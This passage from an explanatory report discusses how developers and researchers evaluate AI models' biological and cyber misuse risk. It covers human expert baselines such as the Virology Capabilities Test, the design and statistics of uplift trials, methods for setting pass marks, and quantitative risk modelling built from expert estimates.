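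Even when the facts are right, a small marginal risk does not excuse everyone involved. Williams and colleagues give the example of someone who worked in five asbestos mines. Exposure in any two of them is enough to cause a fatal disease, so each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway. Some courts would still hold all the owners liable, because accepting that argument from every owner would leave nobody responsible.

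In its February assessment, Anthropic tries to avoid this problem by also considering what the risk would be if every developer had similar models and practices. A company that considers this can't justify weak safeguards by pointing to competitors with weaker ones. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic judged both this industry-wide risk and its own marginal contribution to be "very low but not negligible".

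## Comparing models with people

Evaluators can also compare a model with people, whose abilities are often better understood than those of an earlier model. A human baseline is the score that a defined group of people gets on the same test without the model's help. Knowing that virologists average 22 per cent on a virology test, for example, helps evaluators interpret a model's score of 40 per cent.

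Evaluators can use a human baseline as a reference point for a model's capability, but not for its risk. Hardly any virologists want to hurt anyone, and one who did would also need materials, equipment and time.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known baseline of this kind comes from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers troubleshooting in virus laboratories. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. SecureBio required them to have at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and they averaged almost six years. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them. SecureBio then dropped any questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Of the 322 that remained, 221 include an image.

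To get a baseline, SecureBio gave virologists questions in their stated specialities. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary by people involved in the study, says the experts had not helped to write or review the questions they were given. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except AI language models or colleagues. Each question had 4 to 10 statements, and experts got credit only if they picked out all the true ones. The experts averaged 22.1 per cent.

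The virologists' score of 22 per cent doesn't mean they fail to solve 78 per cent of their laboratory problems. The scoring is harsh because every statement in a question must be judged correctly. Someone who judges each of five statements correctly 74 per cent of the time would get all five right only 22 per cent of the time (0.74⁵), if the errors are independent. The answer key is also the consensus of a few virologists, and SecureBio concludes that individual experts were worse than expected at identifying that consensus.

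The models took the whole test, while each expert answered only part of it. So SecureBio also compared each expert with the models on the questions that expert had answered. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of the experts on this measure.

| Who took the test | Score (per cent) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own specialities | 22.1 | SecureBio |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 39.7 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
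| o3 | 43.8 | SecureBio |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.3 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
| GPT-5.5, before release | 52.0 | SecureBio, April 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, biological classifiers off | About 61 | SecureBio, December 2026 |

The baseline varies slightly between reports. SecureBio now gives it as 21.6 per cent. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21.1 per cent for the questions without images, and puts the full test at 279 questions instead of 322. These differences are trivial next to a gap of almost 40 points, but would matter for a model that scored 23 per cent.

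In its February report, Anthropic notes that all the models exceed the human baseline and says it gives the VCT figures only "to measure trend". Sonnet 3.7 had the company's lighter safeguards and Opus 4.6 had the stronger ones, yet both scored far above the virologists. Anthropic therefore could not have decided which safeguards a model needed by checking whether it beat the baseline.

The comparison with people has since become even less informative. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken the test, so no later model can achieve a better rank. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 61 per cent, 9 points higher than GPT-5.5, which shows that it knows more or is better at this kind of question. But no group of people scored 61 per cent, so the result can't be matched to a level of human expertise. The test can still measure progress, because models get almost 40 per cent of the questions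 wrong.

### LAB-Bench

Anthropic also used four tasks from LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tests by FutureHouse. The four tasks cover interpreting figures, understanding laboratory protocols, working with DNA sequences and planning molecular cloning. Claude Sonnet 4, the most capable model with the lighter safeguards, came close to the human baseline on three tasks and fell well short on interpreting figures. Opus 4.6 exceeded the baseline on all four.

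On LAB-Bench, the human baseline fell between the scores of a model with lighter safeguards and one with stronger safeguards. This does not show that the danger starts at the baseline, because Anthropic had assigned the safeguards by comparing models with Opus 4, and a somewhat easier or harder baseline could also have fallen between the two scores.

Whether a model reaches "expert level" also depends heavily on the test. AI Frontiers reports that o3 scored 78 per cent on ProtocolQA, the LAB-Bench task about protocols, and that the average expert scored 79. On VCT, o3 scored about twice as high as the experts. Both tests involve troubleshooting laboratory procedures, but a developer could cite ProtocolQA to argue that o3 was just below expert level or VCT to argue that it was far above.

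### Designing a human baseline

Evaluators first have to choose which people to compare a model with. On VCT, Zhang and colleagues found that novices with internet access scored 5.1 per cent, against 22.2 per cent for experts. A model that scored 15 per cent would be above the novices but below the experts. For a threshold about helping novices, both baselines are useful, because the gap between them shows how much of the tested knowledge novices lack.

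The same study found that novices who could use AI models scored 27.7 per cent, higher than the experts. However, these novices had up to 90 minutes per question, at least three times as long as the experts. Extra time can't explain the whole result, since unaided novices had the same 90 minutes, but experts might have done better with more time.

Changing the time limit can reverse the result of a comparison. *K-Bench* (2026) cites RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks. On that test, AI agents outscored human experts when both had two hours but fell behind when both had eight, because people gained more from the extra time. Someone making a weapon might have months, so a test with a short limit could overstate how well a model would do relative to people on the real project.

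VCT also tests experts working alone, although they normally work with others. The SecureBio virologist who described the test recalls seeking advice from several colleagues during laboratory work. Suppose three virologists each judge a statement correctly 74 per cent of the time and settle every statement by majority vote. If their errors are independent, the group judges each statement correctly about 83 per cent of the time, and its score on five-statement questions rises from 22 to 40 per cent, about what Sonnet 3.7 scored. Real colleagues share some misconceptions, so the gain would be smaller, but a model that outscores the average virologist may not outscore a group of virologists working together.

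Some evaluations compare models with teams of people. In the competition behind the *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026), teams of up to four people worked on data science problems, and the researchers then calculated where AI systems would have ranked among them. But the teams could use any AI tools they liked, so they weren't a baseline of people working without AI.

Whether to allow human participants AI tools depends on the question. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) let them use a coding assistant based on Claude Opus 4.8, which is reasonable for finding out whether an AI agent can outdo a person working with current tools. That baseline will rise as assistants improve, so evaluators who want a fixed one have to keep participants from using AI, which takes some effort. For *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of computer-based biology tasks, researchers took screenshots of participants' work and compared their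 submissions with answers written by AI.

Pay affects how hard people try. ABC-Bench paid people $200 for each finished task, with a five-hour limit. Someone who finished in one hour earned $200 an hour, while someone who used all five earned $40 an hour, which rewarded haste. Zhang and colleagues paid an hourly rate to most of the novices who answered written questions, with no bonus for good results. This gave them little reason to cheat, but also less reason to persist with a hard question. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well models choose AI experiments, did more to help people perform well. It paid experts to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before they started, then gave them the same computing power and time as the model.

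Human baselines often rest on very few people. The *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026), a test of protein design, recruited 11 researchers. If 11 people's scores on a test had a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average would extend about 10 points above and below it. A model that scored 5 points above that average might be no better than the typical expert.

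Small groups cause a different problem when evaluators compare the model with the best person, as TasteVal does for each task. If scores follow a bell curve, the better of two people scores on average about half a standard deviation above the mean, and the best of ten about one and a half. A developer could therefore make "better than the best expert" easier to achieve by testing fewer experts. The number of questions each person answers also matters. SecureBio reports that GPT-5.5 beat all but one expert on another biology test, and that expert had answered only two questions.

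The scoring rule affects how large the gap looks. If every VCT question had five statements and errors were independent, the experts' score of 22 per cent would correspond to judging 74 per cent of statements correctly, and GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 61 per cent to judging 91 per cent correctly. The model's score is nearly three times the experts' when a question counts only if every statement is judged correctly, but would be about a fifth higher if each statement were scored separately.

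Readers often can't check how a comparison with people was set up. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on tests for models that handle both images and text. Only 49 included a human baseline, and only one of those stated the time limit people were given. Reports on dangerous capabilities have similar gaps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with a reporting standard and found that they included many of the recommended details inconsistently.

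### Why a better score may not replace an expert

The clearest evidence of a gap between test scores and practical help comes from a laboratory trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports how 153 novices spent eight weeks trying to learn a series of laboratory procedures. About half could use leading AI models, which the researchers had chosen partly for their VCT and ProtocolQA scores. They included o3, which had outscored 94 per cent of virologists. Of the people with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core procedures, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with the internet alone.

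The trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and today's models are better than those it tested. But if AI had given novices the equivalent of an expert virologist beside them, the difference would probably have been large.

This is partly because written tests leave out manual skill. Participants had to keep cells free of contamination and judge by eye whether they were healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn these skills better from demonstrations than from text.

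Experts also write the test questions. A VCT question describes the experiment in the right terms and often includes the relevant image. A novice in a laboratory first has to notice that something is wrong, then work out which details matter. In the trial, 40 per cent of the people with AI never uploaded an image. SecureBio accepts that asking such detailed questions takes some expertise, but argues that tutorials and AI models can help novices reach the point where they need an expert.

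People using a model can score much lower than the model does alone, even on a written test. Zhang and colleagues found that AI models working alone scored 49 per cent on a molecular biology test, while novices using AI models scored 25 per cent. A model's own score is therefore a poor estimate of what a novice will achieve with it.

Long projects also require people to recover from mistakes, which a test of separate questions doesn't measure. Cai's *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* describes VCT as limited because it covers only single-turn conversations. Suppose a project involves 20 decisions, an assistant gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, and any uncorrected mistake makes the project fail. An assistant that corrects none of its mistakes succeeds 12 per cent of the time, while one that corrects half of them succeeds 36 per cent of the time. Two assistants with the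 same test score could therefore differ threefold in how often they complete the project.

Evaluators have begun to test these abilities directly. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan and carry out several weeks of laboratory work, including recovering from errors, with no human guidance. The simulation covers much of what VCT omits, but OpenAI does not yet have a threshold above which a result would be concerning.

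Developers already distinguish between outscoring experts and replacing them. Anthropic's much older models had beaten the virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), but Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 still could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. It did judge that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known one.

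### Why a better score still matters

Even so, a developer whose model outscores experts has lost one of the easiest ways to rule out that the model has crossed a threshold. If a model knew much less than virologists about troubleshooting, the developer could argue that it lacked the knowledge a novice would need from it. Developers can no longer make that argument for any leading model.

Comparing a model with experts works better for ruling out danger than for confirming it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95 per cent of models able to give novices dangerous help would beat the expert baseline, but so would 60 per cent of models unable to. An evaluator who initially gave a model a 50 per cent chance of being dangerous should raise that to 61 per cent if it beat the experts and lower it to 11 per cent if it didn't. Beating the experts is weak evidence that a model is dangerous, but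 it leaves the evaluator without the much stronger reassurance of a low score.

AI Frontiers argues that companies have begun to set their cut-offs too high. Virologists have enough skill to cause serious harm, but because they score below the leading models, a company could class someone with their abilities as not concerning. This suggests checking any cut-off meant to rule out danger by asking whether a competent virologist would score below it. If so, a model's score below the cut-off can't show that it lacks dangerous knowledge.

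A developer could reply that virologists also have practical skills that their scores don't reflect, so a model with the same score is less dangerous than they are. This reply is fair if the user is a complete novice, but much weaker if the user is a laboratory technician who has the manual skills and needs help only with troubleshooting.

AI Frontiers also argues that public access to such models raises the risk by orders of magnitude, because a few hundred top virologists have these skills now and hundreds of millions of people could get them from AI. The trial by Hong and colleagues counts against the assumption that access to a model gives people a virologist's skills. But even if only one in 10,000 of 100 million users gained those skills, that would be 10,000 people, far more than the few hundred who have them now. Nobody knows the true fraction, or how many of those people would want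 to cause harm, so the argument is a good reason to run trials but not an estimate of risk.

### Questions to ask about a claim of "above expert level"

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to state how many people took part in a human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited and the conditions they worked under. Someone checking a claim that a model is "above expert level" can start with those details and then ask:

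- Were the experts answering questions in their own speciality, and did the model answer the same questions?
- Did they have enough time, and a good enough reason, to do their best?
- Could they consult colleagues or use AI?
- Is the claim about the average expert, the best expert or a team, and how many people and questions is it based on?
- Would the gap shrink if partly correct answers earned credit?
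- Do earlier models that the developer considers safe also beat the experts?
- Has anyone shown that people who use the model do better at the practical task, and were they the kind of people the threshold describes?
- If the developer still rules out the threshold, what evidence is it relying on instead of the test score?

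## Measuring uplift and choosing the cut-off

An uplift trial measures how much better people do with a model than without it. Evaluators then have to decide how large that difference must be to matter, and adding participants to the trial doesn't help with that.

### How an uplift trial works

The eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues shows the usual steps:

1. Researchers choose harmless tasks to stand in for dangerous ones. This trial had five laboratory tasks, three of which formed the core sequence.
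2. They define success and register their plan before the trial, so that they can't pick a flattering measure afterwards. Hong and colleagues did lower one success criterion after the trial, but before they knew who had been in which group.
3. They recruit people who resemble the attackers in the threshold. Nobody in this trial had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.
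4. They assign people to groups at random, so that only chance can make one group abler than the other. Here 77 people got AI models and the internet, and 76 got the internet alone.
5. They keep everything else the same. Both groups had the same laboratory hours and the same four-hour lesson in using AI.
6. Assessors judge the results without knowing which group each participant is in.
7. Analysts compare everyone they originally assigned. Hong and colleagues kept 25 people in the main analysis who had left early or missed too many sessions. Leaving them out could have biased the result if frustrated people had quit one group more often than the other.

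Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core sequence. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. This result is compatible with AI cutting novices' success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

Most of the secondary results favour AI. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the other group. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in AI's favour would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time. The AI group also finished that task about six days earlier. The researchers tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and for 21 of them, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the AI group. These 21 results aren't independent, because the same people took part throughout and nobody could reach a late step without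 passing the early ones.

In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks to estimate the effect on a typical task. Their estimate was 1.42 times, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

### Why a non-significant result does not rule uplift out

The main result was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to detect a moderate benefit reliably. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Far fewer people succeeded, so the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

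Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend equivalence testing, which rules out uplift only if the whole plausible range lies below a chosen cut-off. The laboratory trial's interval ends at 2.62, so it can rule out a fivefold effect but not a doubling.

Vaccaro and colleagues also argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, which reverses the usual priorities of behavioural research. They want trials to have at least a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, and give fivefold uplift as an example. If 5 per cent of people succeed unaided, a standard formula gives these group sizes:

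| Smallest uplift that matters | Success rate with the model | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 25% | About 75 |
| 2.8 times | 14% | About 270 |
| 2 times | 10% | About 715 |

The groups in the laboratory trial were about the right size for the first row. The cut-off determines how many people to recruit, so evaluators need to choose it before the trial.

### What newer models and other trials add

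Bad advice from mid-2025 models caused some of the failures in the laboratory trial. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) compared participants' conversations with AI to their laboratory notebooks. In one task, people had to choose the right pieces of DNA, a purely computational problem, before starting the practical work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong ones, and only 29 went on to use the right pieces with the right method.

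Twelve of those 29 people (41 per cent) succeeded. The rest of the group might not have done as well with correct advice, because people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. But the finding makes it less likely that novices failed mainly because they lacked manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could well find more uplift.

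Zhang and colleagues got a very different result with many of the same models. On biology tasks done at a computer, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Ten participants did all the written and multiple-choice work, alternating between having AI and not having it. That controls for differences in ability, but with so few people, an unusual group could still distort the result.

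Vaccaro and colleagues recommend adding a third condition, in which the model does the tasks alone. If the model alone does much better than people using it, as often happened in Zhang and colleagues' study, uplift could rise as people learn to use the model, even if the developer releases nothing new.

Large trials take months, so developers will often have to decide about a model before anyone has run one on it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to estimate how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then predicting a new model's uplift from its scores. This would take little work, but there are few trials to learn from, and the newest models score higher than any model in those trials. Researchers at the University of Virginia have a $3.4 million grant to study how benchmark scores track real laboratory capabilities, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation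 Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*.

### Anthropic's planning trial

Anthropic published both a result and a cut-off for its trial of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which developers rarely do. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic judged that uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would create significant additional risk.

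| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| With Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 times |
| With Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 times |
| Score needed to reach the cut-off | 70% | 2.8 times |

Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 but judged Opus 4 too close to the cut-off to rule out the need for stronger safeguards.

The description of the trial doesn't define ±. Read as a simple range, 63 ± 13 covers scores from 50 to 76 per cent, or 2.0 to 3.0 times the control group's 25. The cut-off lies inside that range, which doesn't account for uncertainty in the control group's score. If ± is a standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores are spread, and each group had nine people, the 95 per cent interval for uplift is roughly 1.7 to 3.7 for Opus 4 and 1.1 to 2.5 for Sonnet 4, which supports both of Anthropic's decisions.

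If the ± instead marks a 95 per cent interval for each average, the range for Sonnet 4 extends to about 2.9. The trial alone would then not have been enough to clear Sonnet 4, although Anthropic had other evidence, including findings from experts who spent three days testing both models.

Every participant also made at least one critical mistake, so nobody in any group produced a plan that would have worked. The scores measure only how much of a plan people got right. The lack of working plans is some reassurance about Opus 4, but it is limited because a group of nine would contain no successes 39 per cent of the time even if one person in ten could succeed.

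### Where the 2.8 came from

The 2.8 figure first appeared in the system card for the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7. Before that trial, Anthropic had registered a different cut-off, an average score of 80 per cent in the group with access to the model. It later added that "further threat analysis" pointed to limits of 2.8 and 5 times. Anthropic wrote that it was unsure how uplift in a test translates to the real world and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model, but it did not show the calculation. Outsiders can't check the probabilistic model's assumptions, such as how many people would attempt an attack, so they can't tell whether a different reasonable assumption would have produced 2 or 4 instead of 2.8.

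Anthropic derived the limits for a "real-world" trial and then applied similar limits to written plans. It considered this conservative, because someone writing a plan avoids obstacles such as a lack of laboratory skill or materials. A model that appears 2.8 times as helpful when judged on written plans would presumably help less in practice.

That is plausible, but a 2.5-fold rise in score can mean a much larger rise in the chance of success. Suppose an attack has five steps, and a person's score is their chance of getting each step right. Someone who scores 25 per cent would complete all five about 0.1 per cent of the time, and someone who scores 63 per cent would do so about 10 per cent of the time, which is a hundredfold increase. A lack of laboratory skill could cancel much of that increase, but nobody can tell how much from the scores.

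The ratio also depends on the rubric. Anthropic originally put the uplift from Sonnet 3.7 at about 2.1 times, but it was later 1.53 under Deloitte's updated rubric. The change in marking moved the result by more than the gap between Opus 4's uplift and the cut-off. Easy marks can lower the ratio. If 10 of the 100 available marks were for things everyone got right, removing them would turn scores of 25 and 63 per cent into about 17 and 59 per cent. Uplift for the same plans would rise from 2.5 to 3.5 times, which is above the cut-off.

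By February 2026, Anthropic was using only the lower of the two limits. Its Risk Report listed 2.8 times as the threshold for stronger safeguards, and the report's summary of the trial did not mention the upper limit of five times. Using only the lower limit is more cautious. It also removes a limit that no result could have reached, because five times the control group's score of 25 per cent is 125 per cent.

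The two independent trials fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. Zhang and colleagues' estimate of 4.16 is well above 2.8, while both intervals from the laboratory trial end just below it. The laboratory trial is the fairer comparison because it is closer to the kind of trial that Anthropic derived the cut-off for. It suggests that mid-2025 models were below the cut-off. But Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, since better tools or more skilled users could get more help from the models.

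In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the laboratory trial found fivefold uplift. If they are right, a developer can't assume that risk rises by the same multiple as uplift in a trial.

### Ratios, point differences and odds ratios

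Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the ratio as the main measure of uplift, partly because it is easy to understand and can be compared across trials that use different units. Evaluators can also subtract one success rate from the other, or compare the odds. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 75 per cent chance means odds of 3.

| Success without the model | Success with the model | Ratio | Difference | Odds ratio |
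|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.8% | 2.8 | 1.8 points | 2.9 |
| 25% | 70% | 2.8 | 45 points | 7 |
| 50% | 95% | 1.9 | 45 points | 19 |
| 90% | 99% | 1.1 | 9 points | 11 |

The main weakness of the ratio is that it has a maximum, which falls as the control group's score rises. If half the control group succeeds, even a model that made everyone succeed would only double the rate. No result can reach 2.8 if the control group scores above about 36 per cent. In a 2026 trial by Anthropic, biologists with PhDs scored 64 per cent with a model and 37 per cent with only the internet, so a perfect score would have been 2.7 times the control group's. A developer could therefore make a cut-off of 2.8 unreachable, even by accident, by choosing easier tasks or recruiting more skilled people.

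Ratios are also unstable when success is rare. If nobody in the control group succeeds, a single success with the model makes the ratio infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat an infinite ratio as a sign that the model gives people an entirely new ability and a reason for the highest level of scrutiny. In a small trial, though, it may be due to chance. If 5 per cent of people can succeed unaided, a control group of ten will contain no successes 60 per cent of the time.

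The difference is the most useful measure for estimating harm. Among 1,000 people attempting an attack, the first row of the table means 18 extra successes and the second means 450, although the ratio is the same. But when a task is very hard, a model can easily stay below a cut-off set in percentage points. In the laboratory trial, the 95 per cent interval for the difference ends at about 6 points, so a rule requiring the whole interval to be below 10 points would have cleared the models. Even doubling the control group's success rate would have added less than 7 points.

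Odds ratios have no upper limit, and they treat a fall in failures like a rise in successes. In the last row, failures fall tenfold but success barely rises, so the odds ratio is large while the ratio of success rates stays close to 1. However, people easily misread an odds ratio of 7 as "seven times as likely".

The choice of measure matters most when someone applies a trial's result to the real world, where success is probably much rarer. Suppose a real attack succeeds 0.1 per cent of the time without AI, and a trial produces the result in the second row. If the ratio carries over, the model raises the chance of success to 0.28 per cent. If the odds ratio carries over, the chance rises to 0.7 per cent. The difference can't carry over, because it would imply a 45 per cent chance of success. Evaluators should publish both groups' success rates and the number of people in each, so that readers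 can calculate whichever measure they need.

### How examination boards set a pass mark

None of these measures determines where the cut-off should be. Anthropic wrote that it was unclear where to set a "passing score" for another of its tests, on unusual biological knowledge. Examination boards face the same problem and have developed several ways to turn experts' judgement into a number.

The Angoff method sets a pass mark by adding up estimates of how a borderline candidate would do on each question, like those Impara and Plake asked teachers to make. If the chances of a correct answer on a four-question paper are 90, 70, 50 and 30 per cent, the expected score is 2.4 out of 4, so the pass mark is 60 per cent. For the planning trial, experts would picture a novice whose plan was only just good enough to be dangerous and estimate how many marks the plan would earn for each step. The errors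 people make when they estimate difficulty would then affect the cut-off.

The bookmark method avoids some of those errors by using real results to order the questions by difficulty. Each expert works through them from the easiest and places a bookmark where the borderline candidate's chance of a correct answer falls below some level, often two-thirds. A statistical model then converts that position into a score. This works well if questions that are hard for one group are also hard for another, which may not be true when only one group has AI. AI can make a difficult piece of theory easy while leaving a simple practical step as hard as before, so the questions may need a different order for each group.

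The contrasting-groups method relies less on imagination. Examiners use evidence other than test scores to find one group of people known to be competent and another known not to be. Both groups take the test, and the examiners choose the score that best separates them.

Evaluators could use this method to give the scores in a planning trial a practical meaning. They would ask people to write a plan for a harmless laboratory project and then carry it out. Suppose 200 people do this and 40 succeed.

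| Possible cut-off | Successful people who scored below it | Unsuccessful people who scored at or above it | Total errors | Total if the first error counts ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2 | 80 | 82 | 100 |
| 50% | 4 | 40 | 44 | 80 |
| 60% | 10 | 14 | 24 | 114 |
| 70% | 20 | 5 | 25 | 205 |

The best cut-off is 60 per cent if both kinds of error are equally bad, and 50 per cent if overlooking a capable person is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Evaluators can't work out from the data how much worse one error is than the other, but they would have to state their choice openly.

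Evaluators could also set two cut-offs and investigate further when a score falls between them. Anthropic did this for a set of virology tasks that models do alone. A score below 50 per cent ruled out the need for stronger safeguards, and a score above 80 per cent indicated that the model needed them.

One obstacle to the method is that successes may be rare, as they were in the laboratory trial. At a success rate of 6 per cent, evaluators would need about 670 novices to get 40 successes. They could reduce this number by recruiting people with a range of experience, but the cut-off would then partly reflect how experienced people differ from novices in general.

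Success at a harmless project may also be a poor guide to success at a dangerous one, which nobody can ethically test. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking that results on a stand-in task predict results on other, similar tasks, with an R² above 0.25 as an example minimum. A stand-in could meet that minimum and still leave almost three-quarters of the variation unexplained, making it a weak basis for deciding which safeguards a model needs.

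AI creates a further problem, because evaluators can no longer tell from a plan what its author knows. Someone who scores 60 per cent unaided probably understands most of the plan, but a person who copied it from a model may not know what to do when an experiment goes wrong. They may also do well, because the model can help with that too. The evaluators would have to include people with and without AI, and might find that the two groups need different cut-offs. They would also have to repeat the exercise when models improved or the rubric changed.

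Even a well-chosen pass mark only determines whether each individual passes. If 5 per cent of people pass without a model and 30 per cent pass with one, someone still has to decide whether that increase is acceptable. But comparing pass rates would be better than comparing averages, because attackers don't need to be typical. In the trial of Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic employees who used the model averaged 57 per cent, and one of them scored 91 per cent.

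## Estimating the probability and size of harm

A trial can measure how much more often people succeed with a model, but the resulting harm also depends on how many people try and how much damage each success does. Analysts can estimate these quantities separately and multiply them to get an absolute figure, such as expected damage in dollars per year, which a developer can compare with a limit. Some inputs come from data and others from experts' judgement, though for biological attacks nearly all come from judgement.

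### Building the total from smaller estimates

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes a detailed version of this approach. It splits the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes, because AI could attract new attackers or let existing ones attack more often. It also splits the probability of success into a probability for each step of an attack.

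Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 groups each attempt 10 attacks a year. An attack has three steps, which succeed 40, 25 and 50 per cent of the time, so 5 per cent of attacks succeed (0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5). If each success costs $2 million, the 1,000 attempts cause $100 million of damage. If AI raises the second step's success rate to 35 per cent, 7 per cent of attacks succeed and the damage rises to $140 million. If AI also doubles the number of attempts, the damage rises to $280 million.

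Attackers sometimes have more than one way to complete a step. If two independent methods each work 20 per cent of the time, the step succeeds 36 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8²) when attackers can try both, but 20 per cent of the time when trying one rules out the other.

The full method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a form of attack. The lists that Murray and colleagues use give 560 combinations, so they keep a small number that are realistic, mostly common in the past, and likely to be affected by AI.
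2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the steps of the attack and the damage per success.
3. Estimate each of these for a world without AI, using incident reports, historical rates and expert review.
4. Choose measurements of AI models that bear on each quantity. Murray and colleagues use benchmarks, because uplift trials are expensive and soon out of date.
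5. Ask experts what each quantity would be if attackers had a model at a given level on the benchmark, and repeat this for several levels.
6. Draw values at random from the experts' ranges, calculate the total, and repeat this many times to get a range for the total. This is called Monte Carlo simulation.

Murray and colleagues tested the expert review in step 3 by sending a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified. He objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved one reviewer in a field with plenty of data.

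They also acknowledge that the method could underestimate risk in two ways. First, it does not account for attackers making more attempts when they are more likely to succeed. If AI doubled the success rate and attackers responded by doubling their attempts, the harm would quadruple. Second, the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about averages, so the total may be too low where a few extreme events cause most of the harm.

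### From a benchmark score to a probability

The fifth step is to estimate real-world risk from a test score. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried this for one part of a cyberattack, in which a criminal group creates malware and gets it to work inside a large company. They used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles with the time the fastest human team took to solve each one.

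The researchers picked five puzzles, which had taken the fastest teams from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each puzzle, they asked experts how likely the group would be to succeed if that puzzle were the hardest its AI model could solve. They told the experts that the group would succeed 25 per cent of the time without AI. The experts' answers implied a 30 to 35 per cent chance of success with the AI models of the time, and 40 to 65 per cent with a model that could solve the whole benchmark.

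Fitting a curve through the answers gives a probability for any model. For example, if the curve passed through 35 per cent at two hours and 45 per cent at four hours, it would give a probability of about 40 per cent for a model that could solve puzzles of up to three hours. According to Anterola and colleagues, the best score on Cybench had reached about 93 per cent by July 2026. Leading models are therefore near the top of this curve, and evaluators can no longer use it to distinguish between them.

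The experts worked in two groups. On the second-hardest puzzle, three experts in one group gave estimates between 40 and 60 per cent before discussion, and between 55 and 60 per cent afterwards. Two experts in the other group settled on 33 per cent. The first group thought that a model able to solve such puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited technical skills. The second thought that one can learn little about real attacks from isolated puzzles, because real attacks involve many connected problems. Testing more models on the same puzzles wouldn't settle this disagreement.

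The pilot also showed that experts can easily interpret the same question differently. The researchers discarded the answers of two people who had misunderstood what they were estimating. Others were unsure whether "solve" meant succeeding once or reliably, and the later method defines it as succeeding more than nine times out of ten. Some participants felt pressure to raise their estimate with each puzzle because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. Researchers could test whether the order affected the estimates by giving other experts the same puzzles in a random order.

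### Collecting and combining experts' estimates

Both projects used the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Experts first make estimates alone, then discuss each other's answers and can revise their own. The analysts then combine the revised estimates. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, so experts don't have to reach a consensus.

For each quantity, the experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, and say how confident they are that the true value lies between the two extremes. This procedure is supposed to reduce overconfidence. Analysts should publish the estimates from both before and after the discussion, because in the pilot, someone who saw only one group's final answers would have thought the experts largely agreed.

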